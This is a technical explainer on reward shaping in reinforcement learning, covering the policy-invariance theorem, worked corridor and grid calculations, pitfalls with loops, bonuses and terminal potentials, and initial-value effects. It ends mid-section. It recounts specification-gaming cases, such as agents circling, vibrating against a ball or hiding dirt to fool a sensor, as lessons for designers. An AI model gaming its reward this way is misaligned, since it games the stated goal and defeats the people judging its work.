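# How Reward Shaping Changes the Course of Learning, and How a Shaped Reward Can Mislead an Agent

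## What reward shaping is, and what an unchanged best policy does not promise

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to a reinforcement-learning task to guide the learner before it has found the reward that counts. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives numbers as rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. This works badly when the rewards are sparse, meaning that they come rarely and often only at success. An agent that must fetch a key, carry it across a building and open a door with it can act at random for a very long time without earning a reward, and until it earns one it has nothing to learn from. Adding small rewards for apparent progress makes the rewards dense, meaning that most steps bring some feedback.

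The idea comes from animal training, and the online lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace it to the psychologist B. F. Skinner in 1938. In *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University, Parr (2024) gives the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers. The trainer rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. A dog trainer can watch and adjust the rewards every day, but Parr questions whether that is practical with robots and algorithms. In the classic form of reward shaping, the designer sets the extra reward in advance and does not adjust it as the agent learns.

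Reward shaping can go wrong. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent did well by the reward it was given, but that reward did not match the task of reaching the goal.

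The task reward defines what the agent is meant to achieve, and people judge the agent by it. The shaping term is the extra reward the designer adds during training. The agent learns from the shaped reward, which is the sum of the two.

### States, returns and two ways of learning

At each step the agent is in a state s, which includes everything about the situation that matters for what happens next. It takes an action a, receives a reward r, and moves to a next state s′. The transition dynamics are the probabilities of each possible next state, given the current state and action. The states, actions, dynamics and rewards together form a Markov decision process.

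The agent's aim is to maximise the discounted return,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step counts as 0.81. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best (or optimal) policy is the one with the highest expected return; there may be several that tie. The value V(s) of a state is the return to expect from it under a given policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. A star, as in Q\*, marks the values that belong to the best policy.

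Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps an estimate of Q\* for every state and action, and after each step it nudges the relevant estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is a learning rate and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one. The newer estimate is the reward just received plus the agent's current guess about the rewards that follow, though that guess is mostly wrong early in training. To choose actions, an agent using epsilon-greedy exploration usually takes the one with the highest current estimate, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy's own parameters, making actions more probable when good returns followed them and less probable when bad ones did.

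### The invariance theorem

Which shaping terms can a designer add without changing the best policy? Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the answer on which the field still relies. Assign to each state a number Φ(s), its potential, as a guess of how promising the state is. Then pay the agent the discounted change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

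This is potential-based shaping. Roughly, the agent earns something for moving to a more promising state and pays it back on leaving. (Porteus had established a similar result in 1975, according to *Reward Shaping*, under the name of the transformation method.)

The proof is short. Take any run of n steps through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, and add up the discounted shaping terms:

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
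+ γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
+ γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)
+ …

The payment for arriving in s₁ cancels the charge for leaving it, the same happens at s₂, and so on down the line. Only the two ends remain. If G is the return under the task reward and G′ the return under the shaped reward, then, as Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, write it,

G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends, γⁿ approaches zero while the potential stays bounded, so the middle term disappears. If the run ends, giving the end state a potential of zero also removes the term. That leaves −Φ(s₀), and the agent does not choose where it starts. Every policy therefore loses the same amount, and whichever policy was best before is still best.

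The same argument works for a run that begins in state s with action a, which gives

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

for any policy, including the best one, so that Q\*′(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). There is no a in Φ(s). Shaping moves the Q-values of all the actions in a state up or down together, and the gaps between them stay as they were. Klassen draws the further conclusion that nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. In fact the order of all policies is the same, from best to worst, a point that Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, include in their statement of the guarantee.

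Klassen's slides derive the result a second way, which shows where the shift appears in the learning algorithm. The optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation: Q\*(s, a) equals the expected value of r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′). Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives another Bellman equation, with the shaped reward in place of r and Q\* − Φ in place of Q\*. Q-learning is a sampled version of that equation, so a Q-learner trained on the shaped reward moves toward Q\* − Φ, and the best action in each state stays the same.

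Nothing in either proof requires Φ to be a good guess. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, care about this because they want to use a language model's progress scores as the potential, and such scores can be badly off. They enumerated all four deterministic policies of a three-state task under four potentials, one of them with values 10 to 20 times the size of the task's reward. The same policy came out best every time. (The shift in their numbers is not exactly −Φ(s₀). With a potential of 1 everywhere the best value falls from 0.9 to 0.71, where the formula without its middle term would give −0.1. They left a potential of 1 on the end state, so 0.81 of it comes back. In this task that happens to do no harm.)

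### No other form is safe everywhere

People often take the second half of the theorem, the necessity clause, to claim more than it does. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on feature selection that restates the theorem in full, states that if no potential generates the shaping term F, then there exist transition dynamics and a task reward for which no policy that is optimal under the shaped reward is optimal for the task.

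The designer must choose F before an adversary picks the environment. Parr's intuition for the undiscounted case is that F must add up to zero around every loop of states. If some loop has a positive total, one can build a task in which the agent collects more reward by going round it forever than by completing the task. The clause establishes that potential-based shaping is the only additive form that is safe for all transition dynamics, not that any other bonus will spoil the designer's particular task. Bahrpeyma (2026) warns against this misreading in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, and the abstract by Ng and colleagues includes the qualification "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

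A designer seems to need to know quite a lot about the environment before any form of shaping other than the potential-based one is safe. Jenner and colleagues proved that the potential-based form is still the only safe one when the guarantee has to hold over a much smaller set of dynamics, for instance when the designer knows that certain transitions cannot happen (with some conditions on which transitions remain). More reward changes are safe when the task is fully specified. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies of each given task.

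### A corridor with its potential the wrong way round

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, with a goal just past cell 4. It can step left or right, and a step left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Every other step gives a reward of 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

Suppose the designer gets the potential backwards and uses Φ(s) = (4 − s)/5, with zero at the goal. Cells 0 to 4 then have potentials of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which ranks them in exactly the wrong order, with the cell furthest from the goal highest.

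An agent that starts in cell 2 does best by walking right three times. The reward of 1 comes on the third step, so the task return is 0.9² = 0.81. Under the shaped reward, the three steps give −0.22 (0.9 × 0.2 − 0.4), −0.2 and 1, so the discounted return is −0.22 − 0.18 + 0.81 = 0.41. This is lower than the task return by 0.4, which is Φ(2).

An agent that follows the potential and paces between cells 2 and 1 forever never reaches the goal, so its task return is 0. Under the shaped reward, each step left gives 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.14, and each step back gives 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.24. One round trip is worth 0.14 − 0.9 × 0.24 = −0.076, and each further trip is discounted by another factor of 0.81, so the total is −0.076/0.19 = −0.4. Shaping again lowers the return by exactly 0.4. The table adds two more ways of behaving.

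| Behaviour from cell 2 | Return under the task reward | Return under the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| One step left, then straight to the goal | 0.656 | 0.256 |
| Pacing between cells 2 and 1 for ever | 0 | −0.4 |
| Walking to cell 0 and staying there | 0 | −0.4 |

The last row is slightly odd because both steps towards cell 0 earn a positive shaping reward, and the agent never gives that potential back by leaving. But every step it then spends in cell 0 earns 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08. Over an endless run, these negative rewards cancel the early gains and bring the discounted total to −0.4.

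The theorem holds, and the ranking is the same in both columns. But the first step alone favors the wrong direction, with a reward of +0.14 for left and −0.22 for right, a difference of 0.36. Measured by full returns, right is better by 0.154, with or without shaping. The shaped Q-value of going right is −0.22 plus 0.9 times the value of being in cell 3, which is 0.7 under the best policy. An agent that knows this value goes right, but one that has never seen the goal has only the −0.22 to go on.

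### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem compares policies by their full returns and does not account for the learning algorithm, the training budget or how the agent explores. If an algorithm is guaranteed to converge to the best policy eventually, potential-based shaping preserves that guarantee, but convergence can take much longer than the training run. Bahrpeyma also notes that the classical results concern the safety of shaping and do not establish that it is beneficial.

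A good potential is no protection by itself, either. Müller and Kudenko ran Q-learning on a grid of 25 by 25 cells, with the agent starting in one corner and the goal in the opposite one, and used the optimal value function V\* as the potential. That is the best guidance a potential could plausibly offer: every optimal action gets a shaped reward of exactly zero and every other action gets less. With all Q-values starting at 0, learning converged fast. With all of them starting at −1, or all at 1, it had not converged after 100,000 training steps. The task, the potential and the best policy were the same throughout. (That the starting estimates should matter so much is less mysterious in light of a proof by Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that adding the potential to a Q-learner's initial values produces the same updates as paying it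 the shaping term.)

If a poor potential makes an agent need ten times as many steps as its training allows, the agent will not find the goal, even though the optimal policy is unchanged. Some descriptions of the theorem make slow learning sound like a minor matter. Parr grants that a terrible potential can slow convergence and waste exploration, but calls the damage limited because the optimal policy has not changed. Hounwanou and colleagues write that a poor potential "can only slow learning". The "only" is fair if training time is unlimited, and they do treat the speed of learning as a separate, empirical question, which they leave to later work.

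There are two different failures here. A shaped reward has a wrong optimum when the best policy under it is not the best policy for the task. It has a bad path when the best policy is unchanged, but learning slows down or stalls before reaching it. The backwards potential in the corridor threatens a bad path and cannot produce a wrong optimum. For a wrong optimum, drop the potential and pay the agent a flat 0.2 for each move from cell 2 to cell 1, with no charge for the way back. Pacing for ever now earns 0.2/0.19 = 1.05, which beats the 0.81 for walking to the goal. (A flat 0.1 would be harmless in this corridor, since pacing would then earn only 0.53. Cut the goal's reward to 0.5 and the same 0.1 is enough to make pacing the best policy, which is the necessity clause in miniature.)

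Both failures can look like an agent going back and forth between cells 2 and 1. But the agent with the flat bonus of 0.2 has learned its shaped reward correctly, and further training will only make it pace more reliably. The agent with the backwards potential is collecting −0.4 when it could collect 0.41, and enough further exploration would get it to the goal.

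## Checking first that the shaped reward keeps the right optimum

A designer should rule out a wrong optimum first, because training cannot repair it. With the flat bonus in the corridor, more steps, better exploration and a better algorithm would only make the agent start pacing sooner. The problem doesn't show in the usual plots either, because the shaped reward keeps rising while the agent learns the wrong behavior. Checking for it takes only a list of what the shaping term rewards, the discount factor and some addition, with no training run.

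The invariance theorem guarantees that a potential-based term keeps the right optimum, provided that the code correctly implements the formula and handles the end of each episode (one run from a starting state to wherever it stops). Several common mistakes break one of these conditions, and many designers don't use a potential at all.

### Loops that pay

The standard example is an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had the agent learn to stay upright and to reach a particular place at the same time. Randløv (1998) describes the balancing half in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish magazine article. The agent received the bicycle's lean, the angle of the handlebars and how fast these were changing, and at each step it chose how hard to turn the handlebars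 and whether to shift its weight. Its only feedback was a punishment for falling over. On average, it fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

A penalty for falling doesn't show the agent where to ride, so the reward for driving towards the goal had to do that. There was no penalty for riding away, and the agent rode in circles. Suppose a circle is 20 metres across and the goal is far away. On each lap the bicycle gets 20 metres closer to the goal and then 20 metres further from it. If the agent gains 0.01 for each metre closer and loses nothing for each metre further away, every lap adds 0.2 to its total reward, and it can ride any number of laps. If it also loses 0.01 for each metre further away, the lap adds nothing, ignoring discounting for now.

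Ng, Harada and Russell reported a second case, which they heard about from David Andre and Astro Teller. Because possession matters in soccer, a soccer-playing robot received a reward for touching the ball. It learned to go up to the ball and vibrate, repeating a short loop of touching the ball, losing contact and touching it again, so that it touched the ball as often as possible.

Neither case came with a controlled comparison, but Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues ran one on a small version of the bicycle problem in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. Their agent starts in the top left corner of a 20 by 20 grid and receives a reward for reaching the bottom right corner. The shaping term adds 1 for every move right or down, the moves that lead to the goal. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent with this bonus got worse with training, because it found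 a loop and stopped heading for the goal.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a goal worth 1, the agent earns more by collecting the bonus forever than by reaching the goal. The shortest route takes 38 moves, each of which earns the bonus, for a discounted total of about 32.4 including the goal. Stepping right and left forever from the starting cell earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50.3. The gap is wider next to the goal, where the last step earns 2 and stepping away and back forever earns 49.7. The goal would have to be worth nearly 49 before the agent should enter it.

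The general test is to find the loop, add up its discounted rewards over one lap of n steps, and divide by 1 − γⁿ. This gives the value of going round for ever, to compare with the value of finishing from the same state. The comparison is necessary because a loop with a positive total can still be worth less than finishing. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and the agent stands ten cells away with γ = 0.99. Each step of standing still earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = +0.1, so standing there for ever is worth 10. Walking to a goal worth 1 earns the same 10 from the shaping, plus 0.91 from the goal after discounting. Finishing is therefore better by 0.91, the same margin as without shaping.

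A potential-based reward can also turn into the bicycle reward by accident. If the training code clips negative rewards to zero, the agent is rewarded each time it approaches the goal and never loses that reward when it moves away. The check should therefore add up the rewards the learner receives after any clipping or scaling.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also tried a raw bonus on cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The agent received the bonus for pushing the cart towards the side on which the pole leaned. This did much less harm than in the grid, because the task is to keep going, and an agent stuck in a loop of leaning and correcting is still balancing the pole. But the bonus still changed the optimum, because a policy that holds the pole perfectly still is ideal for the task and collects no bonus.

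### Bonuses for being somewhere

A designer may reward the agent at every step for being near the goal, meaning to reward it for getting there. Let the goal be worth 1 and end the episode, and let each step spent nearby pay a bonus b. An agent next to the goal can finish now and collect 1, or wait for ever and collect

b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, waiting forever returns 100b, while finishing immediately returns 1, so any bonus b above 0.01 makes waiting better than finishing. Considering a single step of delay gives the same threshold. Waiting once and then finishing returns b + γ, which exceeds 1 when b is greater than 1 − γ, and if it is better to wait once, it is better to wait again at the next step.

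With γ = 0.99, an agent that waits forever and collects a bonus of 0.02 per step earns 2, more than a goal worth 1. The safe size of the bonus depends on γ, which people often change for other reasons, such as helping the agent plan further ahead. A bonus of 0.005 is harmless at γ = 0.99 because waiting forever earns only 0.5, but at γ = 0.999 waiting earns 5. With no discounting and a limit of 500 steps, the same bonus makes waiting through the whole episode worth 2.5.

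Forgetting the discount factor in the shaping formula creates a bonus of this kind. Some code pays Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which looks like a tidy measure of progress. But

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The term in brackets is safe. The remaining term is a small reward at every step for being in a state with high potential. Suppose the cell beside the goal has a potential of 1.5, the goal has a potential of 0 and gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.99. Without γ in the shaping term, staying put earns 0 at every step and finishing earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the agent should stay. With γ included, staying earns −0.015 a step, for a discounted total of −1.5, so finishing at −0.5 is better by 1, the full value of the goal.

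Penalties can cause the opposite problem by making the agent end the episode too early. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.02 at every step to encourage speed, the goal is 100 steps away and gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.99. Reaching the goal then brings a return of about −0.9. If the agent can also end the episode by walking off a ledge on the first step, with no further penalty, the best policy is to do so, for a return of −0.02.

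### Potentials left on the last state

The invariance proof requires the term γⁿΦ(sₙ), the discounted potential of the last state, to vanish. The agent can influence where an episode ends, so any potential left on the last state acts as an extra reward for ending there.

Suppose an agent is one step from two exits, with γ = 0.9. Exit A gives a reward of 1 and has a potential of 0. Exit B gives a reward of 0.6 and has a potential of 0.8. Without shaping, A is better. With shaping, and leaving out the −Φ(s) that both choices share, A scores 1 and B scores 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.32, so the best policy is now to leave by B. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a more extreme example, in which one exit has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the exit with no reward scores higher whenever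 γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

Grześ had earlier suggested omitting the shaping term on the final step, but in the 2017 paper he shows that this fails because it only moves the problem back by one state. Suppose each exit lies two steps from a start with a potential of 0, and the states just before A and B have potentials of 0 and 0.8. If the last step carries no shaping, the route to A scores 0.9 and the route to B scores 0.72 + 0.54 = 1.26. The 0.72 is the shaping reward for approaching B, and no later shaping term cancels it.

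The solution is to keep the shaping term on the last step and set the potential of the final state to zero. The route to B then ends with a penalty of 0.8, discounted to 0.72, and its score falls to 0.54, the same as under the task reward. The penalty only takes back the shaping reward the agent has already received on the way, though penalizing the agent as it succeeds can look perverse to a designer who wants the goal to have the highest potential. A positive potential on the goal does no harm when there is a single goal and no other rewards, since it only makes the reward for reaching the goal larger. It can do harm when the episode can end in a second way, or when the task also rewards something else along the way.

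A time limit creates a great many second ways. If training stops every episode after 200 steps, then whatever state the agent is in at step 200 is a final state, and its potential counts. Grześ's rule covers this: the potential is zero for the state in which this particular run stops, and the same state keeps its ordinary potential when the agent passes through it in the middle of another run. (The same care applies to planning algorithms that search ahead to a fixed depth, since each simulated run stops somewhere too.)

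*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in tasks with a goal, shaping preserves the order of all policies that reach the goal within the time limit. It concludes that designers can ignore the bias from an uncorrected time limit in such tasks. However, the theorem as stated does not cover policies that never reach the goal, which are the ones to worry about. Suppose the goal is worth 1, has a potential of 0 and is ten steps away, with a limit of 20 steps and γ = 0.99. Finishing brings 0.91, but if a nearby cell has a potential of 5, staying there until time runs out brings 0.82 × 5 = 4.1. Keeping every potential between zero and the value of the goal prevents this, because the potential left at the time limit is then always worth less than finishing before it.

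For tasks without a single goal, Canonaco and colleagues derive how long an episode has to be for the best policy to survive. The distortion at the cut-off, from the leftover potential and from the task rewards the agent never gets to collect, is at most

γᴴ [Φmax + Rmax/(1 − γ)]

where H is the length of the episode, Φmax the largest potential and Rmax the largest reward per step. This has to be smaller than the gap in value between the best policy and the second best. With Φmax and Rmax both 1 and a gap of 0.01, that takes about 920 steps at γ = 0.99 and about 11,500 at γ = 0.999. Zeroing the last potential is a good deal easier than running episodes of that length, although it removes only the shaping's share of the distortion.

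Setting the last state's potential to zero is a mistake when the training code treats a time limit as an interruption. Some code does this by adding the estimated value of the last state, which stands for the rewards the agent would have collected if it had continued. That estimate comes from the shaped reward, so it is already lower by the potential, Φ. If the last state is really worth 0.5 and has a potential of 0.8, its shaped value is −0.3. Keeping the potential gives 0.8 − 0.3, which is the correct 0.5, whereas setting it to zero leaves −0.3. The potential should be zero exactly when the algorithm treats the value of the last state as zero.

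### Advice about actions

So far the potential has depended only on the state. An expert often knows something more specific, such as which action to take, and Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to cover this in 2003. The shaping term becomes

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The sum along a run cancels as before, but what remains at the start is −Φ(s, a), which differs from one action to another. The shaped Q-values are therefore Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), and the gaps between actions have changed.

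An action-dependent potential lowers each action's learned value by that action's potential, so the actions the expert recommends lose the most. Suppose going right is worth 1 and going left 0.8, and the expert correctly recommends right by giving it a potential of 0.5 and left a potential of 0. The shaped values are then 0.5 for right and 0.8 for left, so an agent that takes the action with the highest shaped value goes left. To recover the optimal policy, the agent has to add the potential back and choose the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a). Code written for ordinary potentials doesn't include this step. If a designer switches to an action-dependent potential without adding it, the agent can choose the wrong action even when the advice is perfect.

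Even specialists have made mistakes in this check. Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted experts to be able to state advice as a plain reward, such as the 1 for moving right or down, without causing the agent to loop. Their method learns a second set of value estimates from the advice with its sign reversed, and uses those estimates as a potential that changes during training. They argued that only the potential at the beginning of training remains when the terms cancel, so the agent needs no correction if that potential starts at zero.

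Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that this is wrong. The leftover term is the potential at the time the agent takes the action, and by then it is no longer zero. Once the second set of estimates has settled, the potential of an action is minus the value of the advice that follows it. Subtracting that potential from the task's Q-value therefore adds the value of the advice back in. The result is what the agent would have learned if the designer had added the advice directly to the reward, so the loop returns.

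Behboudian and colleagues reproduced the original finding that the method speeds up learning when the advice is good. The earlier experiments had not tested whether advice could lead the agent to a worse policy, so the flaw went unnoticed. Putting in the missing correction restored the right policy in their tests, but good advice then no longer made learning faster. (Other methods can turn an arbitrary bonus into a safe one.)

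### Doing the check

The check fits on a page, and the designer should do it with the same discount factor and rewards that the learner will train with.

1. List everything the shaping term pays for. For each item, find the quickest way to undo it and do it again, and add up the discounted rewards around that loop. Divide by 1 − γⁿ and compare the result with finishing from the same state.
2. Put the agent one step from the goal and compare finishing with staying there for ever, or until the time limit. Then do the same from the starting state, and include the option of ending the episode early by failing.
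3. Write down every way an episode can end, including crashes and time limits. For each, check that the last state has a potential of zero if the algorithm gives it a value of zero, and its ordinary potential if the algorithm estimates a value for it.
4. If the potential depends on actions, look for the line of code that adds it back before the agent chooses.

Nobody can check every loop by hand in a large environment, but it is practical to write a few simple policies, one that does the task and some that cheat, and score them all before training. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, did this for a simulated cleaning robot on a 5 by 5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The robot could carry dirt to the bin or hide it under a rug, and the training reward came from a simple sensor that counted cells not showing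 dirt. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that hid the dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor and delivered nothing, while a policy that carried dirt to the bin scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 loads on average. The sensor reward therefore gave the agent no reason to prefer delivering the dirt, and hiding it took less work.

Osei then trained an agent on the sensor reward plus a potential-based shaping term, on one fixed layout. Its final policy scored 23 on the sensor, where 20 cells show no dirt before the robot moves, and delivered no dirt. The sensor reward already made hiding dirt under the rug the better policy, and adding a potential to a reward doesn't change which policy is best. So the designer also needs to score the cheating and honest policies on the task itself, by the standard people will use to judge the agent.

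## Working out what the agent learns from its first rewards

Even when a shaped reward has the right optimal policy, it can still steer the agent badly during learning, and much of that depends on the first few times the agent tries a move. An agent that has never reached the goal can only compare the reward it just received with its initial value estimates. The same shaped reward can therefore encourage a move in one program and discourage it in another that differs only in those initial values. A designer can work out which will happen with a few lines of arithmetic.

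### Shaping as a change of initial values

Wiewiora proved that shaping amounts to a change of initial values for Q-learning with a table (one stored number for each action in each state). The proof compares two learners that have the same learning rate and the same sequence of experiences. The first starts from a table Q₀ and receives the shaped reward. The second starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task reward. According to the proof, each entry changes by the same amount in both tables, so the second table always equals the first plus Φ(s).

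The proof is by induction. Before training, the claim holds because neither table has changed. Suppose it still holds after some number of steps, and the next experience is an action a in state s that brings a reward r and leads to s′. The first learner's error, the bracketed term in the Q-learning update, is

δ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The second learner gets no shaping term, but its entries are higher by the potential, so its error is

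δ′ = r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Φ(s′) is the same for every a′, so it can be taken outside the maximum as γΦ(s′), and the two errors are equal. Both learners then change the entry by α times that error, so the gap between the tables is still Φ(s), and the same argument applies at the next step.

In the corridor, for example, a helpful potential is Φ(s) = s/5 with zero at the goal, which gives cells 0 to 4 potentials of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The discount factor γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. The first learner starts with zeros everywhere. A step right from cell 2 gives it a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.14, so its estimate for that move rises from 0 to 0.014. The second learner starts with estimates of 0.4 in cell 2 and 0.6 in cell 3. It receives no reward for the same step, but its new target is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so its estimate rises from 0.4 to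 0.414. Both estimates rise by 0.014.

Equal updates lead to equal behaviour only if the agent chooses actions by the differences between their values. Wiewiora calls such rules advantage-based. Examples are epsilon-greedy and softmax exploration, which picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. A rule that made probabilities proportional to the values would not be advantage-based. With values of 0.1 and 0.3, it would pick the better action 75% of the time. Adding a potential of 0.4 to both values would reduce that to 58%.

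For a table-based learner, a potential is a guess at the value of each state, and Wiewiora advises writing that guess into the table and leaving the rewards unchanged. Citing earlier work, he also warns that if the initial values are below the true ones, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach a goal, because the first move it tries looks better than the untried ones and it keeps repeating that move. With initial values above the true ones, trying a move lowers its estimated value, so the agent goes on to try others, and it reaches a goal in polynomial time when moves have predictable outcomes.

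The equivalence extends to Sarsa (a relative of Q-learning that updates towards the action the agent actually takes next) and to versions that spread each update back over recent steps. Devlin and Kudenko, in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved it for several agents learning at once. The equivalence fails if the potential changes during training.

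Neural networks have no such guarantee. The algebra of a single update still holds if the code adds Φ(s) to the network's output as a fixed offset. But a table entry keeps its initial value until the agent tries that move, whereas each update to a network also changes its estimates for states the agent has never visited. An untrained network's estimates also depend on its random weights, rather than all starting at one chosen number. When Müller and Kudenko tested untrained networks on a pole-balancing task, the estimates mostly fell between −1 and 1.

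### Which first moves the agent will repeat

Suppose every entry in the table starts at the same number, Q₀. The first time the agent makes a move, its target is the shaped reward R′ plus γ times the best estimate in the next state, which is also Q₀. The estimate for the move goes up if R′ + γQ₀ is greater than Q₀, or

R′ > (1 − γ)Q₀

Müller and Kudenko derive this condition for the first update. R′ is the whole shaped reward, including any task reward for the step. If the condition holds, the move now looks better than the untried ones in that state and the agent repeats it. If R′ is smaller than the right-hand side, the move looks worse and the agent tries something else. Good shaping must therefore make R′ exceed the right-hand side only for moves that make progress, and keep it smaller for all others.

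From cell 2 of the corridor, a step right earns +0.14 and a step left earns 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.22. The table shows the estimates after the agent has tried each step once, starting from three initial values.

| Initial value | Reward a move must beat | Estimate after one step right | Estimate after one step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.014 | −0.022 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.994 | 1.958 |
| −3 | −0.3 | −2.956 | −2.992 |

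With an initial value of 0, the shaping works as intended, raising the value of right and lowering the value of left, whichever the agent tries first. With 2, both values fall when the moves are tried, so the agent has to try every move before it can favour one, which is slow but thorough. With −3, both values rise. If the agent happens to go left first, it then prefers left until it tries right at random and finds that right is better. With ε at 0.05 and two actions, it picks right at random on about one visit in 40.

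The two moves from cell 2 get opposite signs for any initial value between −2.2 and 1.4, but other cells narrow this range. In cell 0, walking into the wall gives a reward of exactly 0, so any negative initial value makes the agent favor repeating that move. The step into the goal gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. No future rewards follow it, so its target is the reward alone, and the condition is R′ > Q₀ without the factor of 1 − γ. (Müller and Kudenko keep the factor for final steps, which is correct only if the end state also starts at Q₀, but they say the end state's value must be zero.) The initial value therefore has to lie between 0 and 0.2 for every first update in the corridor to go in the right direction.

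Before training, a designer can do this sum for a few moves: a step forward, a step back, a step that changes nothing, and each kind of step that ends the episode. The moves at the edges of the task will probably determine the answer, as they do here. The condition applies only to first updates, because the target changes once the estimates in neighbouring states have changed.

### Why the ideal potential failed from −1 and from 1

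The condition explains the earlier result on the 25 by 25 grid, where the ideal potential V\* worked with initial values of 0 but not with −1 or 1. With this potential, optimal moves earn a shaped reward of 0 and all other moves earn less. The arithmetic below assumes a discount factor of 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.1, which Müller and Kudenko used in their other grid experiments.

When estimates start at 1, a move has to earn more than 0.05 to raise its estimate, and none does. The agent must therefore try every move in every cell many times while the estimates fall towards their true values. The best move's true shaped value is 0, and each update lowers its estimate by only half a percent. With four moves in each of 625 cells, 100,000 steps give each estimate an average of about 40 updates, enough to lower a best move's estimate from 1 to about 0.8.

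If values start at −1, a move's value rises above those of untried moves only if its reward is greater than −0.05. Optimal moves meet this condition, but so do many bad ones, because V\* is small far from the goal and the penalties for losing some of it are small too. The penalty for a step directly away from the goal is less than 0.05 in any cell 15 or more steps from the goal, and the agent starts 48 steps away. The penalty for walking into the wall of the starting corner is only 0.0045. The agent therefore prefers whichever move it tried first over most of the grid.

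An initial value of 0 is close to ideal, but it leaves optimal moves tied with untried ones. Trying a bad move lowers its estimate, while an optimal move earns 0 and its estimate doesn't change. Müller and Kudenko found that runs with this initial value converged fast but took many more steps to settle down, because the agent couldn't tell an optimal move from an untried one in rarely visited cells.

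They report that a fourth initial value, 0.01, solved this problem "by being pessimistic with regard to the optimal actions", but their own inequality implies that 0.01 is mildly optimistic. With Q₀ = 0.01, a move's estimate rises only if the move earns more than 0.0005. An optimal move earns 0, so its estimate falls slightly, from 0.01 to 0.00995, and the untried moves then look better. This initial value could still break the tie, because the agent would go on to try the other moves, and their estimates would each fall further than the optimal move's.

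A pessimistic setting would be slightly below zero, so that the value of the first optimal move the agent finds rises above the rest and stays there. A few lines earlier, the paper recommends an initial value between zero and the smallest penalty for a wrong move. On this grid, that range is about −0.09 to 0, so −0.01 would have been a good choice. Either the experiment used −0.01 and the paper dropped the minus sign, or the authors ran 0.01 and described it wrongly. The two values affect learning differently, which matters to a designer who copies the setting.

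### Shifting the potential to fit

If the initial values don't suit the potential, the designer can change the potential instead, which is useful with a neural network whose initial values are hard to set. Müller and Kudenko add the same constant to the potential of every state except the end states:

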